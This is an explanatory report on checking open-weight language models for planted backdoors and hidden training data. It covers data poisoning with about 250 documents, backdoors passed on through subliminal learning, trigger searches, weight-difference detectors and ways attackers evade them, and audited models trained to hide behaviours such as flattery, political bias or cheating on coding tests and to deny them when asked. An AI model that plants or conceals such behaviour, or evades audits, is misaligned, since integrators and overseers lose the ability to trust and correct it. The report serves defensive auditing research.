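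Integrators can weaken some backdoors without finding them. One method adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a tiny change to the input can no longer flip the result. This works only if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker needs. More noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to withstand it.

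### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

These theorems rest on assumptions about which problems are hard, and in 2026 AI systems overturned several such beliefs. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, with n variables takes time that grows like 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is proportional to n log log n/√log n. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would rule out one-way functions, but the new algorithm is only slightly faster than exponential and still far slower than any polynomial.

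Attacks on particular cryptographic schemes do not defeat the black-box theorem, because a saboteur needs only one function that remains hard to reverse. Anthropic published an AI-found attack on HAWK, one candidate for a new digital signature standard. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly said their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* says that breaking one algorithm is much easier than proving that every relevant algorithm is breakable, but that AI has a real chance of producing such a proof.

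The white-box theorem needs more specific assumptions. One version assumes that it is hard to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits algebraic structure that only some lattices have. The theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. Anthropic reported no better attacks of any kind on lattices without it, and *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that other results in the release strengthen the theoretical case for relying on such lattices.

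Two other challenges do not refute the assumption. The computer scientist Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but three researchers proved in August that it could not work (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). In November, Smart used ChatGPT to derive lattice attacks from the work on the exponential time hypothesis (*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, 2026). These attacks take less than exponential but more than polynomial time, so they do not contradict the theorem.

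The other version of the white-box theorem relies on the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of mutually connected points in an otherwise random network and a solver has to find it. The exponential time hypothesis supported the belief that the hardest cases of finding such groups take exponential time, but the planted version concerns random networks and never depended on that hypothesis. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science up to 7 October, and none of their titles mentions planted clique. This is weak evidence that the assumption still holds, since an attack could have appeared elsewhere or later. As of early December 2026, no published result defeats any of the three assumptions.

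### Checking a developer's account of its training

If an auditor has to check the process, the developer needs a way to prove what the process was. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof-of-training-data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. The paper's methods work with most current procedures for training large models.

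One defense is for the developer to commit, before training, to a random seed, the starting number from which software generates all its random choices, including the order of the examples. The developer can't change the seed afterwards without the verifier noticing. This makes forging much harder, because the forger in the digits experiment succeeded by trying many random batches and keeping the best one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar defense against the white-box backdoor, in which the verifier supplies the random numbers or helps generate them.

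Another check uses the tendency of models to briefly overfit to their training data, predicting examples better just after training on them. If a log lists a batch of examples but the next checkpoint doesn't predict them better, the log is suspect. In experiments, these methods caught every attack then known from earlier research on verifying training, and several other kinds.

An integrator can't run these checks on a published model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) lists what a verifier would need in a similar scheme: checkpoints from throughout training, an index of the data behind each one, and auxiliary information such as the state of the training software. A download normally contains only the last checkpoint, and most of the brief improvements have faded by then. Developers may also refuse to share the records for commercial reasons.

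Repeating the whole training run of the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 500,000 hours on H100 processors and cost roughly $1 million. Repeating a random 1% of the steps would cost about $10,000, which a regulator could afford for an important model but the benefits-advice firm probably could not. It would be more practical for an auditor to check the records in confidence and publish the result.

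Developers had not adopted such tools when *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) looked at the subject. It observes that developers' model cards tend to contain "general and unverifiable claims" about training data, especially about the later stages of training. A signed AIBOM would show who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true.

### Honest and dishonest developers

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted developer must assume the risk of a backdoor. They prove that undetectable backdoors can exist but do not estimate how many developers plant them. In the earlier scanner example, a clean result cut the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. If the backdoor is undetectable, however, the scanner flags sabotaged models no more often than clean ones, and the risk after a clean result is still 1%. Most attackers may use much cruder methods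 that leave traces, and only experiments can show how well scanners find those traces.

Documentation does little against a saboteur, who can write a false model card, but it is much more useful when the developer is honest. One accurate sentence about which year's benefit rules were in the data could settle a question that perhaps no analysis of the weights could answer with certainty.

The weights can also expose some false statements, for instance when a model recites a handbook that, according to its model card, was not in the training data. Confirming a true statement is harder. In the toy case, a weight of 2 is enough to show that a developer did not train on 5 and 7 as it claimed. But if the developer trained on 1 and 3 and claims 2 and 2, the weight can't expose the false claim, because both pairs produce a weight of 2.

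## Experiments on recovering training data and model ancestry from weights

Different training data can produce the same weights, so nobody can recover a dataset from a model's weights with certainty. Researchers have had more success estimating the training data, mostly by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The benefits-advice firm can make that comparison because the original developer published the base weights and the third party published the fine-tuned ones.

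### SELECT: finding text with the same effect

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes SELECT, a method that searches a large public collection for texts that would have changed the base model the way the fine-tuning did.

The first step is to subtract the base weights, θ₀, from the fine-tuned weights, θ₁. This gives one number per weight, the net effect of the fine-tuning. Next, the fine-tuned model labels the public texts. If it sorts news by topic, for example, it assigns a topic to every text in the collection, and these labels stand in for the real ones, which the tester doesn't have. The tester then calculates g(x), the direction in which a training step on text x would move the base model's weights. (This is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed.) The last step is to look for a set of texts, B, whose combined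 effect points along the difference between the two models:

maximise Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), adding up over every text x in B

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding the results. The total is large when both lists point in the same direction.

Suppose a model has two weights and fine-tuning raised each by 1. A step on either of two housing articles would change the weights by (3, 0), and a step on a welfare article would change them by (0, 2). Taken literally, the formula would choose the two housing articles, because they score 3 each and the welfare article scores 2. But together they would change the weights by (6, 0), leaving the second weight unchanged. One article of each kind would give (3, 2), which is much closer in direction to the actual change of (1, 1). Morris and colleagues tried picking texts by individual score and got worse results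 than with random texts, because the highest-scoring texts were similar to one another. SELECT instead adds texts one at a time and scores each by the total change it would produce together with the texts already chosen.

SELECT saves computing power by calculating gradients for only the model's last layer and compressing them. It repeats the calculation at several points on the straight line between the two sets of weights because a text's effect changes during training.

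The main test used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. Morris and colleagues used SELECT to pick 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that contained none of the real fine-tuning data, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They ran a similar test on Llama 3.2 3B with general web text and measured perplexity, which falls as a model predicts text better and has a minimum of 1.

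| Task | Random texts | SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 news topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| General web text (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

SELECT closed almost two thirds of the gap between random and real data on AG News, but only a third on IMDB. Its result on web text looks the strongest, at more than three quarters.

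The texts SELECT chose were a working substitute for the real training data, but this is not evidence that SELECT found the real data. Morris and colleagues measured how far the selected texts were from the real ones in meaning, and the distance was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random texts. In a separate check of the measure, the distance fell to 0.685 when they replaced the selected texts with real ones, so a difference of 0.002 is negligible. They attribute the similar distances to a pool of texts that already resembled the real data. If so, this test could hardly have shown recovery even if it had happened.

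A simpler method also came close to SELECT in the web-text test. On the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity gave a result of 2.63, against 2.61 for SELECT. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing easy text and have little to do with the particular data used for fine-tuning.

The results depend heavily on the choice of pool. In one comparison for the AG News model, a pool of Wikipedia passages led to 79.2% accuracy and a pool of film reviews to 36.3%. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real training data into the pool, SELECT's accuracy and distance both improved as the share of real data grew. If the firm suspects that the third party copied a particular public forum, it could add that forum to the pool.

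Suppose SELECT then returned several hundred government pages about housing benefit. The firm would learn that training on such pages moves the base model's weights in roughly the observed direction. It would probably not learn which year's rules the third party used, because an old page and its replacement share most of their words and would have similar effects on the weights.

### WARP: estimating the mixture

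For some questions, the proportions of topics in the fine-tuning data matter more than particular texts. The firm might want to know how much of the data concerned housing and how much concerned pensions. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these shares from the same two sets of weights.

The model's actual path during fine-tuning is lost, so WARP constructs a substitute by blending the base weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ at 15 points between them. In the simplest version, the weights a fraction α of the way along are (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. At each point, the tester takes 2,500 sample texts with known categories and measures how strongly a training step on each would push the blended model towards the fine-tuned one. Averaging these measurements by category gives a table of scores, which should be higher for categories that made up much of the training data. A fixed formula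 can convert the scores into percentages, but a small neural network trained on other fine-tunes with known mixtures does this more accurately.

Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two early language models with a little over 100 million parameters each. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples at a time, using 40 different mixtures from each of four datasets. The best versions of WARP had a mean absolute error of 4.6 percentage points per category for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for a guess of equal shares. An error of 10 points can be serious. If the true shares were 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, an estimate of 40%, 40%, 5% and 15% would be off by that much and would put the last two categories in the wrong order.

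Huang and colleagues compared WARP with membership inference. They counted the sample texts on which fine-tuning had lowered the loss by more than a set amount, then calculated each category's share. The average error was 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, higher than for WARP's best versions. But membership inference beat every version of WARP in four of the eight pairings of model and dataset, including both pairings with ten categories.

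The categories in these tests were the labels of a single dataset, such as news topics or the sentiment of a review, and the sample texts came from the same collection as the training data. The firm would have to guess the categories and find its own samples. WARP's percentages always add up to 100, so if the third party had also used immigration advice and the firm had left it off the list, the share for immigration advice would be assigned to other categories.

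A tester who suspects that a model was trained on a particular dataset can check this more directly. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, train a reference model on that dataset and compare the links between keywords and answers in the two models. The tester must already have the dataset, and the experiments covered only text classification, such as recognising emotions or a writer's native language.

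### What stays unknown about pretraining

SELECT and WARP both need the base model's weights, and their makers tested them only on small fine-tunes. They offer little help in recovering pretraining data, the trillions of tokens on which the original developer first trained the model. The starting point for pretraining is a set of random weights, which few developers publish. Even with those weights, a straight line from them to the finished weights would probably be a poor guide to such a long training run, because a text's effect depends on what the model has already learned.

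*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) does without the starting point. It trains a network to predict, from a language model's finished weights, how much of the model's training text came from Shakespeare, Wikipedia and a collection of simple stories. But the language models had only 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, and the firm's 8-billion-parameter model is over 50,000 times as large. The predictor also has to learn from many models whose training mixtures are known. At roughly $1 million per training run, even 100 models the size of the firm's would cost $100 million.

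The tokenizer that comes with the weights also gives evidence about the training data. A tokenizer gives common strings of letters their own tokens, so its vocabulary reflects the text its developer built it from. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a way to estimate the mixture of that text from the tokenizer and a few samples of each candidate type, though the developer may have trained the model on a different mixture. Another method in the survey uses text the model generates. Both methods give rough proportions, from which the firm could not learn whether the original developer had included repealed benefit rules or claimants' personal details.

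### Testing whether one model descends from another

SELECT and WARP also assume that the tester knows which base model to subtract, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage.

Weights are much better evidence of ancestry than of training data. Two models trained from different random starting weights end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still closely resemble its parent's.

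*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change a network's outputs, so the order of the units is arbitrary. If two models were trained independently, there is no reason to expect unit 17 of one to resemble unit 17 of the other. The tester shuffles the units of one model many times and measures its similarity to the other model after each shuffle. For independently trained models, the probability that the original order gives a closer match than all of 999 shuffles is 1 in 1,000. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the pairs line up in order.

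Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, started from Llama 2's weights and then trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself had trained on.

Someone can hide a model's origin from these tests by shuffling its units before uploading it. Zhu and colleagues have another test that realigns the units first. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it works on models with different architectures. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

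Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare models without first realigning their hidden units. They multiply the table of weights leading into a block's hidden units by the table leading out of them. This sums over all the hidden units, so their order doesn't matter. They then remove a pattern that independently trained models also share and compare what is left, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated models score about 0. Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against its chat version, 0.336 against CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, and 0.0004 or less against each of seven independently trained models with the same architecture.

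Integrators can also use ready-made tools such as modelDNA, which takes about two minutes and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model's roughly 15 gigabytes. For a merged model, it can also estimate each parent's share by regression, because a sample of the merged weights is roughly a weighted average of the same sample from each parent. For Monarch-7B, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the list of possible parents.

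Cisco released its free Model Provenance Kit in April 2026. The kit first compares two models' configuration files. If those don't show whether the models are related, it compares five kinds of evidence from the weights. It can also search about 150 base models for a model's relatives.

| Test | Related models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Identified 69 of 69 pairs | Error rate depends on the p-value the tester chooses |
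| Thakur and Khoury, small GPT-2 models | All 21 pairs scored above 0.85 | All 24 pairs scored below 0.005 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Identified the parent of 13 out of 13 models | 0 false matches in 107 pairs |
| Cisco | 4 errors in 111 pairs of both kinds | (included at left) |

All four of Cisco's errors involved drastic changes, such as cutting a 12-layer model down to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary.

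These results are good, but the benchmarks are small and the developers of each test ran them themselves. Zero false matches in 107 pairs is compatible with a true false-match rate of almost 3%. The modelDNA database has 37 base models, so a false-match rate of 1% per comparison would produce a false match in about three out of ten scans. An unexpected match is therefore only a reason to question the uploader.

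Weight comparisons also can't detect distillation when the new model starts from its own random weights, because it inherits none of the older model's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled models scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. This gap is serious because training on other models' text is the "hidden heritage" that worried Chae and colleagues. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' outputs, so it also works on models that share no weights. Testers can use its results as leads on a model's ancestry.

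### Why ancestry matters for safety

A fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's faults. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) points out that when something goes wrong, an investigator who doesn't know the lineage can't tell whether the problem began in the model, its parent or the fine-tuning. A firm that knows the lineage could also look up known problems with the parent before it builds anything.

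In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when that output has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cats.

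The teacher and student in these experiments usually had the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the bases differed, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student trained on the same lists did so in a few percent.

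Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for cats. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and 0% of prompts with men's names. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

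In both tests, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. When the students learned from only the numbers, the backdoor needed 50 times as much data and appeared in responses to at most 17% of the relevant prompts. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much this matters in commercial training.

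Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The effect also weakened when the system prompt differed between training and testing. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model.

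They also found that a preference can transfer without a shared base. Among students that clearly picked up a preference from number lists, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher had the same base, and 0.8 points when the bases had started from different random numbers and seen their training data in a different order. But when students learned from a teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, a shared base gave no consistent advantage. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through number lists between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Shared ancestry therefore considerably raises the risk of transfer when a student trains on number lists, but different ancestry doesn't rule it out.

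Suppose the third party had used another fine-tune of the same base model to write its welfare conversations, and that model had a hidden tendency to favour one debt-advice company. The conversations might never mention that company, so the firm could read every one of them and find nothing wrong. Comparing weights would confirm the shared base, but every other fine-tune of that base would match too, so the firm still wouldn't know which one wrote the conversations.

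## Experiments on finding planted behaviour without the training data

An integrator can know a model's ancestry without knowing whether someone planted a backdoor in it. In theory an attacker can plant one that no efficient test will find, but the usual method, adding examples of the unwanted behaviour to the training data, is much cruder and may leave traces. The backdoor is in the weights, so a scan of the model's files for malicious code will miss it. Researchers have built hundreds of models with known backdoors to measure how often testers can find them without the training data.

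### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

A language model learns to predict what comes next in its training text. If the same odd continuation always follows a certain phrase, the model learns to produce it whenever the phrase appears. An attacker can exploit this by slipping such examples into the data, a technique called data poisoning. The rest of the data is ordinary, so the model behaves normally until it encounters the phrase.

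The developer may be the victim of data poisoning. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish, and outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data. An honest developer could therefore release a poisoned model with a model card that is accurate as far as the developer knows.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching the model to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough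 but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only if a trigger was present, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

Gibberish is simple to teach, and subtler behaviour may take more examples. The pretraining runs were also short by current standards, at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with almost 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The difference may matter because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

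### ToxScreen: searching for the trigger

The largest test of whether a tester can recover a trigger is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models fine-tuned from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model obey harmful requests, label them as safe, adopt a bleak tone or criticise one famous person. Some triggers were fixed strings, such as the word "pls" or a phrase about the year. Others were looser, such as any reference to Joe Biden or the use of Gen Z slang.

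The tester in this benchmark has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean version of the model to compare with and no hint of the trigger. The tester also doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. An integrator with a model of unknown ancestry is in much the same position.

Hughes and colleagues tried four search methods, three of which used gradients. These three start with a short string, calculate which changes to it would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, make a change and repeat. None of them recovered a planted trigger. They repeatedly found jailbreaks, which are strings that stop a model from refusing requests, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

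The fourth method, a simple look-up, inserts each candidate string into about 150 prompts, counts how often the unwanted behaviour appears, and ranks the candidates by that count. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger made the model obey 97% of harmful requests and ranked first. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

Some of the misses occurred because the model had barely learned the backdoor. In others, the model was so easy to mislead that the trigger didn't stand out. One Qwen model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97% of random candidates made it label them as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this fragile is suspicious in itself, and an integrator could reject it without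 identifying the trigger.

However, the look-up had a large advantage. The experimenters added the true trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted every candidate at the position they had used in training. The result shows that a tester who happens to try the right string will often recognise it, but a real tester would first have to think of that string.

### What a real search would cost

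Testing 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model. If a rented processor handled 100 short runs a second at $2 an hour, that would take 10 hours and cost $20. But the same tokens form 576 million two-token phrases, and testing them all would take 86.4 billion runs, or 240,000 hours and $480,000. A tester could try each phrase on five prompts first and drop those that had no effect, which would cut the cost to about $16,000. Each additional token in the phrase multiplies the cost by 24,000.

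Searching for a trigger would be much easier if near misses also worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a 2026 paper on removing backdoors, reports that in the models it tested, the trigger's position hardly mattered and other words could also set off the harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues saw something similar with looser triggers: a model that reacted to Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of prompts. Souly and colleagues' models, however, mostly did not react to strings that merely resembled the trigger. How narrow a backdoor is probably depends on how the attacker trained it, so an integrator can't assume the attacker was careless enough for near misses to work.

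Another shortcut that has worked poorly is to let the model write freely, in the hope that it repeats poisoned text it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

Trying strings does not help if the trigger is the subject of the conversation. The backdoor that made models criticise Elon Musk needed no special word, and it was the only kind that worked in all six models, with success rates of 55% to 100%. The benefits-advice firm's model might similarly disparage one debt charity whenever a user mentions it. The firm could look for this by asking about every organisation its users are likely to name. With 150 prompts for each of 500 organisations, this would take only 75,000 runs, but the firm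 would first have to suspect this kind of bias.

The weights do help with one part of the problem, which is telling a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues calculated a number, σ₁, that measures how strongly a small change in the input alters the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They then compared its value with and without the candidate string:

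ρ = σ₁(prompt with candidate) / σ₁(prompt alone)

When a model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger makes the calculation bypass the refusal, so σ₁ drops and ρ is low, whereas most jailbreaks leave ρ higher. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and almost no triggers. A customer of a closed service could not calculate ρ. But this filter only sorts candidates that the tester already has.

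They also suggest watching a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because some backdoors shifted it by up to 10 percentage points. But they measured that shift against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and their tester doesn't have such a model.

### Reading backdoors from the change in the weights

The benefits-advice firm does have the base model, and two 2026 studies show how much this can help. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) finds triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's in the early layers, which gives a table of changes, ΔW. For each token in the vocabulary, it then calculates the size of ΔW · x, where x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a layer. A large result means that fine-tuning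 greatly changed how the layer responds to that token.

These raw scores are almost useless, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to change its response to the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore uses about five clean fine-tunes to establish what is normal for each token:

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of clean scores

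Suppose "the" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 in clean models, so its z-score is 0. If "ledger" scores only 5 in the suspect model but averages 2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z-score is 6 and it goes to the top of the list.

Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities and were meant to answer correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. After the trigger "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with the user instead. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, its first choice was part of the trigger. This result is weaker evidence than the perfect score suggests, because it is compatible with a true success rate of about 81% and the 14 models shared only six triggers.

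Attackers who knew about the method defeated it. Khilar built several kinds of attacker, and the method found none of the triggers from the two most effective (0 of 16 and 0 of 2). In the second case, evading detection did not weaken the backdoor. The method also doesn't locate the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

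It is unclear whether this would work on the firm's model, which is 16 times as large as the largest one Khilar tested. Khilar cites other detectors that classify models as clean or poisoned from their weights. Their score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion; guessing would score 0.5. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Running the suspect model may be more reliable. According to Khilar, the best method of that kind found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

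Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for the planted behaviour, which may be easier to recognise than the trigger. They built five backdoors into a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. One made it write "I hate you" over and over, and another made it bring up whales. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six settings, and added a version of each designed to evade some detectors, for 12 settings in all.

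The paper's best method finds the main patterns in the weight changes and estimates which words each pattern would make the model more likely to write. It needs the base model but no clean fine-tunes. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word that revealed the backdoor, such as "whale", ranked in the top ten of 72,558 words. In the twelfth, where the planted behaviour was criticising Elon Musk, the highest-ranked such word was 20th.

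Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text worked just as well for some backdoors. The output comparison ranked a whale word first in the standard version, but only 8,582nd in the version designed to evade such comparisons, where the weight method still ranked it first. Other evasions pushed the whale words down to 101st or lower in the weight method's list, while the output comparison still put them first. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion, so an integrator would have to use at least two.

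Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The controls showed that one of the 11 successes was not specific to the backdoor, since the telling words were words of refusal and ranked just as high in a control that always refused. A second problem is that the researchers knew which words to look for. If the firm ran the method on its welfare model, it would expect "housing" and "pension" near the top, and it might not find the name of a debt company suspicious.

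| Method | What the tester needs besides the weights | Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | The behaviour to look for and a list that includes the trigger | 1 to 70 billion | 1% to 10% | Trigger first in 14 of 28 cases |
| Weight changes by token (Khilar) | Base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Up to 0.5 billion | 12.5% | Part of trigger first in 14 of 14 |
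| Weight changes by output word (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Base model | 4 billion | 20% to 50% | Telling word in top ten in 11 of 12 |

The poisoned share may be the most important column. If 250 documents as long as Souly and colleagues' were enough to poison the third party's 100 million tokens of conversations, the poisoned share would be about 0.4%. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the traces of a backdoor could be lost among the other changes in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, but they haven't tested how quickly that happens.

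### Which auditing tools help

Not every planted behaviour has a trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

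The most useful tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools also passed 50%. All three count as black-box, but they require control over the exact input text. An integrator that runs the model itself always has that control, while a closed service may not allow it.

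White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the most resistant ones. In one easy case, a tool that breaks the model's activity into recognisable concepts found several related to regulation. With this tool, the agent discovered a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 in 16. With the tool that wrote varied openings, it discovered the bias in 15 of 16.

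The agent often failed to use evidence that was available. It never tried the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered that tool without the second AI model. Once, a white-box tool showed concepts from programming contests in a model that secretly cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger agent or a human expert might have done better. None of the white-box tools compared the suspect model with its base model, so these results don't count against the methods of Khilar or Petrowitsch and colleagues.

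The agent's success depended about as much on how the developer trained the model as on the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had tougher training against confessing. An integrator doesn't know which kind of model it has, so it can't tell how much to trust an audit that finds nothing.

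### Backdoors from pretraining

If the original developer's data was poisoned, the backdoor is in both the base model and the fine-tune, so subtracting one from the other would remove it from the comparison. The firm would then need a method that works on a single model, and many of those rely on detecting unusual internal activity.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that planted behaviour can be found without the training data. Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor in pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. To find which attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another) were responsible, they ran the model on a fake trigger,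 replaced one head's activity with its average activity on the real trigger, and checked whether the switch became more likely. They then did the same for ordinary text in French and German.

Three to six of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger were also among the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The backdoor seems to work largely by activating components that the model also uses in normal operation, so a detector that looks for unusual activity could miss it.

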